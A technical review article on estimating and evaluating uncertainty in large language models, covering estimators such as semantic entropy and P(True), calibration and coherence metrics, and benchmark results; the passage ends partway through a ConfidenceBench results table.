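# Open challenges in quantifying uncertainty for large language models

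## What is uncertainty in a language model, and how is it estimated?

Uncertainty quantification for large language models is the study of estimating how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its false statements usually read as fluently as its true ones. Researchers have therefore built dozens of uncertainty estimators, which are procedures that score an answer, or the question itself, by how likely the model is to be wrong. Some use the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. Others repeat the question and compare the replies, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or measure activity inside the network. Different estimators often give conflicting scores to the same answer.

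### Tokens, strings and claims

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of one, the draw follows the computed probabilities, and as the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token almost always wins.

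Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x*:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)$$

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains why this number should not be read as the probability that the answer is true. One reason is that the model's probability for an event is split between different wordings of it, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". Another is that people do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Language models lean towards describing bananas as green, probably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

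Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model trained to imitate human text will give "heads" a probability equal to the word's share in writing about coins. A model trained to answer correctly should put all its probability on "heads", because that guess is right most often. Neither probability reflects the coin's 60% chance of heads. Chat models go through both kinds of training, so it is unclear what their token probabilities estimate. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gave an early sign of this problem. After Anthropic tuned its models at the time on human feedback, their probabilities no longer matched how often they were right, though flattening the distribution with a temperature of 2.5 largely restored the match.

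Wagner and Abend conclude that a user who wants a probability should have the model write one out. Their argument is theoretical, and it does not rule out using token probabilities to rank answers, because a score can be lower for wrong answers than for right ones without being the probability that an answer is true.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and no agreed definition

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it lies in the question or the world, and epistemic when it comes from what the model does not know. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei et al., 2025) gives an example of each. Uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature is aleatoric because no amount of training data can eliminate it. The seventh decimal of the square root of 2 is 5, and when OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered 6, the only cause was missing knowledge, which makes the uncertainty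 epistemic.

In classical machine learning the distinction has an exact form. Take every setting *w* of a model's parameters that is compatible with the training data *D*, weighted by plausibility. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give the standard decomposition:

$$H[p(y \mid x, D)] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big] + I(y; w \mid x, D)$$

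*H* is entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads and is zero when one outcome has all the probability. The left side is the total uncertainty. The expectation on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' distributions, which is the aleatoric part. The mutual information *I* measures how much the models differ from one another, which is the epistemic part. For example, the uncertainty is all aleatoric if every model gives heads a probability of one half, and all epistemic if half the models give all the probability to "Paris" and the other half give it all to "Rome".

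This calculation needs many models, and training a large language model is too expensive to repeat for this purpose. Most estimators therefore return a single number instead of separate values for the model's lack of knowledge and the question's ambiguity. Researchers disagree about whether any of these estimators can distinguish the two.

Researchers also disagree about what uncertainty means for generated text. Shorinwa and colleagues call it a "widely-known, yet vaguely-defined concept" and treat it as more or less the opposite of confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead defines uncertainty as a property of a question and confidence as a property of a particular answer. It also finds the aleatoric–epistemic distinction insufficient and sorts uncertainty by whether it concerns the input, the reasoning,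 the parameters or the prediction. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls the old distinction "too crude" and proposes the categories of input, parameters, token probabilities and decoding (the procedure that picks tokens). These schemes only partly overlap, and experimenters cannot directly observe an answer's uncertainty under any of them. They can observe whether the answer was right, so they usually test uncertainty scores against correctness.

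### Reading the token probabilities

Suppose someone asks a model who was the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Literature. The right answer is Selma Lagerlöf, who won in 1909, but the model replies "It was Grazia Deledda". Deledda won in 1926. The scores given for this question are invented, and each word counts as one token.

Let the four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.98. The sequence probability is their product, 0.31. Much of the loss comes from the word "It", which has no bearing on who won the prize. Long answers also score lower than short ones simply because they multiply more factors. The usual repair is length normalisation, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities:

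$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)$$

This converts back to a probability of 0.75 per token. The same four numbers can therefore give 0.31 or 0.75, depending on a convention. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that this convention has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

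When a model reasons before answering, the probability it assigns to its final answer is conditional on the reasoning it has already written. That probability therefore doesn't account for how often the model would have reached a different answer through different reasoning.

### Asking again

Another approach is to ask the model the question ten more times at temperature one and measure sampling agreement, the share of replies with the same meaning as the answer being tested. If that answer is "Grazia Deledda", and four replies read "Grazia Deledda", three "It was Grazia Deledda", two "Selma Lagerlöf" and one "Pearl S. Buck", sampling agreement is 7 out of 10, or 0.70.

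Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of replies. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues refined it a year later. After sampling, a language model compares the replies and puts two in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. The procedure then adds up the sequence probabilities within each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and computes the entropy over the groups *C*:

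$$SE(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x) \ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

When token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version of semantic entropy uses each group's share of the replies instead. For the Nobel question, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which give a semantic entropy of 0.80. Counting the four wordings separately would give 1.28. With ten replies, the entropy ranges from zero if they all agree to 2.30 if they all differ. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with a question about the capital of France. If "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, merging the first two cuts the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

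Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model, using LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random right answer gets a better score than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier on activations.

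Those are small or old open models. Ou and colleagues have since compared 21 estimators on the newer Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3. Results varied with the task, but the two best scores overall measure the similarity between every pair of answers, without sorting them into strict groups. This suggests that the general idea of comparing repeated answers has held up better than the particular formula, though none of these models is among the most capable available today.

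The grouping step is fragile. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, LLaMA 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The procedure put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer. It also misses mistakes that a model repeats every time, because consistent answers have low entropy.

### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which uses the model to judge its own answer. The prompt repeats the question, gives the proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability that the model assigns to option A. In a variant, the prompt also lists five sampled answers, which helped considerably on short-answer tasks. The scores of Anthropic's 2022 models clustered near 0.5 when the prompt had no worked examples, but tracked accuracy much better when it had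 twenty. For the Nobel question, we assume P(True) is 0.55.

Stated confidence is simpler still. The prompt asks for an answer and a number between 0 and 100, and that number is the score. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) classes this number as a separate channel from the token probabilities. P(True) is a quantity inside the model's output distribution, while stated confidence is generated text, so the two can disagree. The model could write "95%" after its answer about Deledda even if its P(True) for that answer were much lower. How far to trust stated confidence is one of the main disputes in the field.

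### Training a classifier

The remaining family of methods uses activations, the internal values a network computes to produce an output. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model, with an additional output, to predict the share it would get right. This score, called P(IK) for "I know", applies to the question, before the model answers. When they asked a 52-billion-parameter model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall to the prompt raised it to 78%.

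Farquhar and colleagues used a version that needs less compute. It leaves the language model unchanged and fits a logistic regression to its final activations. Such classifiers can do very well on questions like those they were trained on. In Kang and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-3 8B, the SAPLMA classifier reached an AUROC of 0.850 on trivia, compared with 0.799 for semantic entropy. Suppose the classifier returns 0.40 for the Nobel question.

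A classifier can also predict whether a response is correct without access to the target model's activations or other internals. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained an external model to do this using responses from seven language models. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on held-out responses from the same seven models. This figure is not comparable with SAPLMA's because the tests differ, but it raises the question of how much the activations add.

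### Access and cost

| Estimator | Score for "It was Grazia Deledda" | Access needed | Cost beyond the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.31 | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| The same, length-normalised | 0.75 | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Sampling agreement | 0.70 | Text only | Ten more answers, plus comparing them |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 (0 = full agreement) | Text only for the discrete version | Ten more answers, plus comparing them |
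| P(True) | 0.55 | Probability of one token | One short call, more if the prompt lists samples |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | Text only | A few more tokens |
| Classifier on activations | 0.40 | The model's internals | Marked answers and training, then almost none |

Many of the methods in this table cannot be used on the strongest commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which of these models return token probabilities. Anthropic's Claude models never have. Google's Gemini did at version 2.5 Pro but stopped at 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do so only in some configurations, and then for at most five candidate tokens per step, down from twenty in GPT-4o. The list ends in March 2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that no frontier provider exposes activations. The three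 frontier models it tested did not return token probabilities either, so the five methods that need token probabilities and the eight that need the model's internals could not run on them. This is why so many careful studies of uncertainty use small open models, and their results may not carry over to frontier models.

Repeated sampling works with any model, but it now takes more computation. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested six current closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on questions about images. Even when the prompt asked for a direct answer, the models produced hidden reasoning on between 52% and 100% of queries, depending on the model and the question set. Each extra sample may therefore require a full round of reasoning. Agents need even more computation because they take many steps to finish a task, and drawing ten samples at each of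 fifty steps requires 500 generations. For this reason, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) restricts its experiments to prompt-based methods, which need only one pass and no access to the model's internals.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of an uncertainty score is abstention, or declining to answer when the score indicates too much uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were substantially more accurate than the full set. However, abstention also withholds some answers that would have been right. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as this kind of safety check in medical workflows.

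A system can pass a doubtful case to a stronger and more expensive model instead of refusing. *R2V Agent* (2026) trains a router to decide when to switch from a small model to a stronger one. Removing the features based on token probabilities lowered the success rate only slightly on a programming benchmark, from 93.3% to 92.8%, but more on tasks in a computer terminal, from 93.3% to 90.9%.

An uncertain answer can also be referred to a person. Liu and colleagues describe a clinical system that flags uncertain diagnoses for a specialist, and Shorinwa and colleagues describe a robot that stops to ask for guidance. Both depend on where the operator sets the cut-off. Suppose a library's enquiry service sends every answer that scores below 0.6 to a librarian. The service would have sent the wrong answer about Deledda if it used raw sequence probability, P(True) or the classifier, but not if it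 used length-normalised probability, sampling agreement or stated confidence. Semantic entropy would need its own cut-off, because its score of 0.80 is not a probability. Kang and colleagues point out that most estimators have this problem. Converting their scores into usable probabilities generally requires a set of reference questions, often with known answers.

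## What should a good confidence score do?

A cut-off of 0.6 has a definite meaning only if about 60% of the answers that score 0.6 are right. This property is calibration. For a confidence score *c*, it requires that for every value *p*,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p$$

A calibrated score can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, so researchers also measure how well scores rank answers.

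### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. System B gives 0.95 to its right answers and 0.60 to its wrong ones. B's scores are more useful because a cut-off of 0.8 rejects its three wrong answers and keeps its seven right ones, whereas any cut-off for A accepts or rejects all ten.

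The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its number of answers:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is zero. B's answers fall in two of ten equal-width bins. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 for the seven right answers and 0.60 for the three wrong ones, so B's ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.215.

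The Brier score compares each confidence $c_i$ directly with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A scores 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21, and B scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.60² = 0.110.

AUROC looks only at order. With $c^+$ for the confidence of a right answer, $c^-$ for that of a wrong one, and half credit for ties, as *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) specifies, the formula is:

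$$AUROC = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

Each system's answers form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A gives both answers in every pair the same confidence score, while B always gives the right answer the higher score.

| Measure | Perfect score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.21 | 0.110 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

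Anyone who chose by calibration error alone would pick A. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a system can push ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. B's fault is also easier to repair. With enough labelled examples, an engineer could learn that the answers B scores at 0.60 are usually wrong, and lower that score. Such an adjustment wouldn't help A, because A gives every answer the same score.

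The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with a forecaster who thinks an event has a 60% chance. Reporting 0.60 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and reporting 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the forecaster could lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65 instead of 0.60.

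However, Brier scores are hard to compare between models of different accuracy. A system that gets 95% of its answers right and gives 0.95 to all of them has a Brier score of 0.0475, well below B's, even though its confidence scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures that separation but depends only on how the scores rank the answers, not on their values. If B gave 0.02 to its right answers and 0.01 to its wrong ones, its AUROC would still be 1.0. AUROC therefore suits scores that are not probabilities, such as semantic entropy, although errors in labeling answers as right or wrong can distort it.

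### How much a calibration error depends on the evaluator

If the evaluator used two bins for system B instead of ten, all its answers would fall in the upper bin. Average confidence there is 0.845 and accuracy is 0.70, so ECE would drop from 0.215 to 0.145 without any change in the system.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that a model's expected calibration error (ECE) can change with the binning rule. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and state its confidence from 0 to 100. Its ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got 0.115, 0.145 and 0.078. GPT-5.2 is better calibrated under each rule, but a reader who compared its 0.082 from one paper with Maverick's 0.078 from another would conclude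 the opposite. The problem is worse because the models use few of the available numbers. In each of the six models they studied, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of replies, so moving one bin edge can shift a large share of the answers into a different bin.

Within a single study, methods may well keep the same ranking when the bins change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed ECE under five binning rules for a model that returns probabilities instead of text. The original scores had errors between 0.133 and 0.156. Two correction methods reduced the error under every rule, and the same method had the lower error each time.

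ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. Chance produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, and because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. A perfectly calibrated system that assigns 0.70 confidence to each of ten answers will often get six or eight right instead of seven, and its expected ECE is 0.11. With 1,000 answers, the expected ECE is only 0.012. System A's error of exactly zero would therefore be partly luck.

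*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the size of this bias can differ between models, so it may not cancel when comparing them. That paper subtracts an estimate of the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction to the scores and uses the improvement on separate data as its estimate of calibration error. Noise no longer inflates this estimate, but a poor correction can make it too low.

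### Ranking answers for rejection

Someone who plans to withhold doubtful answers will want to know how quickly the rest improve. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures this. The evaluator rejects answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average quality of those that remain. Rejecting B's three lowest-scoring answers raises accuracy from 70% to 100%, while rejecting three at random leaves it at about 70%. PRR compares the areas under such curves:

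$$PRR = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The oracle is an ideal score that rejects every wrong answer first. A PRR of 1 means a score does as well as the oracle, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A negative value means uncertainty is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls "perverse". B's PRR is 1, and A's is 0 on average if the evaluator breaks ties at random. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation.

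Papers compute it differently. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) covers all rejection rates and keeps tied answers in their original order, so A's result would depend on the order of the questions. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50%, because rejecting more than half of the answers is rarely practical.

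PRR and AUROC can also rank methods differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) compared two versions of a score for models that write calls to software tools. One version had the better PRR on all ten sets of test cases, whether the calculation stopped at 30% or 50% rejection. The differences in AUROC were small, and each version did better on some sets. One likely reason is that AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a right and a wrong answer, whereas a PRR that stops early depends mostly on the answers that a user would reject first.

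### Calibration within subgroups

Whether a score is calibrated depends on the dataset. Suppose that five of A's ten questions ask for the capitals of US states and five ask for academic citations. A gets all five capitals right but only two citations. Its confidence of 0.70 is 0.30 too low on capitals and 0.30 too high on citations, yet its overall ECE is zero. For a user who asks only about citations, the same score has an ECE of 0.30. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) uses this pair of topics to argue that overall calibration is too weak a guarantee for models that people use for so many different tasks.

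A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group *g* on a chosen list:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p,\ x \in g) = p$$

The groups may overlap, so one question can count both as medical and as written in Spanish. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures a group's error by squaring the gap at each confidence value and weighting the square by how common that value is. System A's error is 0.09 for both capitals and citations.

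*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) found a serious subgroup failure in models of that time. The models used census data to estimate the chance that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Among people with the same true chance, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people. For Yi 34B the difference was 0.13. These scores estimate income rather than whether an answer is right, but confidence scores can fail in the same way.

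A confidence score can't be expected to be calibrated on every subset of questions. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, note that on the subset a model gets wrong, any confidence above zero is miscalibrated. Only a score that identified every error could pass that test. A fair test needs groups that can be identified before the answers are marked. The groups also need to be large, because even a perfectly calibrated score can easily look miscalibrated on ten questions.

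### Do confidences obey the laws of probability?

Matta and colleagues mainly propose testing whether confidences are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could account for all of them. They ran their main tests on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They compared stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among 16 sampled answers.

Their normalization test checks whether a model's confidences in conflicting answers sum to one, as they should when only one answer can be right. A model fails if it gives 0.95 to "Grazia Deledda" and, in a separate conversation, 0.90 to "Selma Lagerlöf" for the same question. On 1,500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, the sums differed from one by an average of 5.055 for stated confidence and 4.132 for P(True). The model often gave nearly full confidence to several incompatible answers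 to the same question. Sampling agreement always passes this test because the shares of the different answers sum to one by definition.

The conjunction and entailment tests use two-part questions from *MuSiQue* (2021), a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. An example of the type is "In which country was the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Literature born?" The first part is to identify Lagerlöf, and the second is to say where she was born. By the product rule,

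$$c(\text{whole question}) = c(\text{first part}) \times c(\text{second part} \mid \text{first answer})$$

If a model has a confidence of 0.5 that the person is Lagerlöf and 0.9 that Lagerlöf was born in Sweden, its confidence in the whole answer should be the product of the two, 0.45. The average deviation from this rule was 0.257 for sampling agreement, 0.268 for P(True) and 0.060 for stated confidence.

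The less demanding entailment test requires only that confidence in the whole question be no higher than confidence in the second part when the name Lagerlöf is supplied, because the whole question should be no easier to answer. When confidence was measured by sampling agreement, the model's scores violated this rule on 31.0% of questions.

Stated confidence did better on the conjunction test only because nearly all its values were at an extreme. If every confidence is 1, the product rule holds because 1 = 1 × 1, and the entailment rule holds because 1 is no higher than 1. Matta and colleagues explain the low violation rate on the entailment test (4.9%) the same way.

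Their own results contradict their claim that calibration error rewards saturation. On SimpleQA, root-mean-square calibration error was 0.778 and 0.700 for the two saturated scores, compared with 0.251 for sampling agreement. A saturated score looks well calibrated only on questions that the model nearly always gets right.

Smaller runs covered nine other models, with entailment results for five. The violation rate ranged from 14% for Llama 3.2 3B to 40% for Llama 3 8B. The reported standard errors imply that each rate is based on only 14 to 40 questions. None of the five models is close in capability to the strongest models of 2026.

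### Incoherent beliefs or a faulty measurement?

Sampling agreement measures how often a model writes an answer, so treating it as the model's belief assumes that the two match. Matta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a check. If an estimator's confidence stays the same when the question is rephrased but still breaks the laws of probability, the fault probably lies in the model's beliefs. Sampling agreement fails this check because rephrasing changed it by 0.163 on average. So by the paper's own criterion, the 31% figure does not establish that the model's beliefs are incoherent, although the paper describes the violations as model-level failures.

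Sampling noise probably explains some of them. If the true agreement were 0.70 for both the whole question and its second part, two independent sets of 16 samples would show higher agreement for the whole question about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue against noise because inconsistency grew as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16, but that result was for rephrased questions, not entailment.

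Li, He and Li (2026) provide better evidence that the estimator matters in *Beyond Calibration*. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released in August 2026, whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to one. Over 480 pairs, token probabilities summed to 0.74 on average, while the model's stated probabilities summed to 1.05. The same weights produced errors in opposite directions, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how the probability is read out.

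Another weakness of the entailment test is that a model can answer the whole question correctly despite getting an intermediate step wrong. A model that mistook Astrid Lindgren for the first laureate would still answer "Sweden". If other clues in the question point to Sweden more strongly than Lagerlöf's name does, the model can coherently have higher confidence in its answer to the whole question.

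MuSiQue was designed to prevent such shortcuts and partly succeeded. A model that used only single paragraphs scored 32.0 out of 100 on its questions, compared with 64.8 and 60.1 on two earlier datasets. *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (2024) reports that an annotator checked 100 questions from a version of MuSiQue and found that 9% still allowed a shortcut. *REALHOP* (2026) rebuilt MuSiQue questions to include tempting wrong answers, and the average accuracy of six older models fell from 57.9% to 18.2%. This drop shows how much harder the questions became, but not how often the models had used shortcuts on the originals. If the 9% figure is about right, shortcuts could explain some of the entailment violations but probably not most of them.

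Researchers have also found incoherence in newer models, though its size varies enormously. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They treated the replies as betting prices and computed the profit a gambler could guarantee. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. A gambler who bought the first two bets and sold the third would be sure to gain 0.033.

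The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, roughly a hundredfold difference. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Like calibration, coherence depends on the test conditions. For GPT-OSS-120B, asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, and adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt could increase it tenfold.

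A model's probabilities can also satisfy one law of probability and violate another. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed almost exactly to one, but the model sometimes rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

### Which uses need coherence?

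*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether it is reasonable to demand coherence from a model that learns from incoherent text. Whatever the answer, incoherence is a problem for anyone who uses the numbers as probabilities. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 in its answer to the whole Nobel question and 0.6 in its answer to the second part. If the first answer entails the second, changing both confidences to 0.7 lowers the total Brier penalty in every possible outcome. The penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.18 if both answers are right, from 0.80 to 0.58 if only the second is, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if neither is. Predd and colleagues proved that an improvement of this kind exists for every incoherent set of forecasts, under any proper scoring rule.

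Confidence scores can be coherent and still be useless. Li and colleagues point out that a system can pass all their tests by giving each of three labels a probability of one third, whatever the text, even though those scores convey no information.

Coherence matters most when software combines several confidences or acts on logically related questions. An agent that multiplies its confidences in successive steps relies on the product rule. A moderation system that asks whether a post breaks a rule should reach the same decision when an engineer rewords the question as a negative. Li and colleagues' 480 pairs each contain a statement and its negation. With a cut-off of 0.5 on its stated probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B accepted both or rejected both in 57 of the pairs.

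A user who reads "80%" beside a single answer needs scores that are calibrated on questions of that kind, and so does an operator who sets a cut-off based on how harmful an error would be. Neither necessarily needs the scores to be coherent across different questions.

Some uses need only a good ranking. If a library's staff have time to check 10% of answers, they can check the 10% with the lowest scores, whether or not the scores are probabilities. Matta and colleagues argue that even abstention and passing cases to a stronger model require coherence, but their results suggest otherwise, at least when the operator fixes the share of cases to pass on. Sampling agreement broke the entailment rule on nearly a third of questions, yet its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.559 and 0.596 for the two saturated scores, so it would have been the best of the three for choosing which answers to check.

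## Is there a common benchmark, and how do current models score?

There is no common benchmark for uncertainty in language models. The main benchmarks use different questions, take different scores from the model and report different metrics, so a model can rank high on one and low on another.

### What each benchmark measures

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Panov, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2026) describes LM-Polygraph as an open-source toolkit for comparing uncertainty estimators, with more than forty methods and a large benchmark. A researcher runs many estimators on the same answers from one model to see which estimator ranks the answers best. This helps researchers choose a method for that model, but it doesn't show which model is best at detecting its own errors.

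Other benchmarks fix the method and compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from 2025, has each model state its confidence in each answer, and reports calibration error along with accuracy. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses stated confidence but scores it with the Brier score. It describes two earlier benchmarks. UBench combines existing datasets into a broad multiple-choice test, and AbstentionBench tests whether models decline unanswerable questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, tests whether a model declines factual questions that it would get wrong.

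| Benchmark | Questions | Score taken from the model | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Polygraph | Existing datasets | Any of 40 or more estimators | Prediction-rejection ratio |
| UBench | Multiple choice, from existing datasets | Stated confidence | Calibration error |
| AbstentionBench | Unanswerable questions of many kinds | Whether the model declines | Share of such questions declined |
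| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | Stated confidence | Calibration error, beside accuracy |
| ConfidenceBench | 200 private multiple-choice questions | Stated confidence | Brier score |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 private factual questions | Whether the model answers or declines | Right answers minus wrong ones |

On very hard questions, calibration error mostly measures overconfidence. If a model gets 5% of the exam right and states 85% confidence on average, its error is at least 80 points. A successor that got 60% right and still stated 85% could have an error of only 25 points, even if it were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Calibration errors from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to progress since then. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a refined 1,000-question version of the exam, HLE-Diamond, which is scored only on whether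 answers are right.

AA-Omniscience and ConfidenceBench rank Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in opposite orders. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score of 36 models on AA-Omniscience, 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, answered slightly more questions correctly (39%, against 36%), but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right, for a net score of about −10. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 at high effort came fourth of 15 models and Claude Opus 4.1 came eleventh. These results are compatible because a model that gives a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 30% loses little on ConfidenceBench, but loses a point on AA-Omniscience that it could have kept by declining to answer.

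### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published ConfidenceBench in July 2026. Its 200 questions have four options each and fall into four categories of 50. Spatial questions describe a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom, which someone then turns upside down on a table. Mathematics questions take several steps, and one slip in rounding leads to a plausible wrong option. Word-lookup questions concern exact wording, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The "unknowable" questions concern things like the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day.

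The prompt's instructions are to give a letter and a confidence, as a whole number from 0 to 100, with 25 defined as a random guess. Fifteen models answered every question three times, and one volunteer answered every question once. The last column below gives the Brier score each would have had if its confidence in every answer had equaled its overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
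|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
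| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
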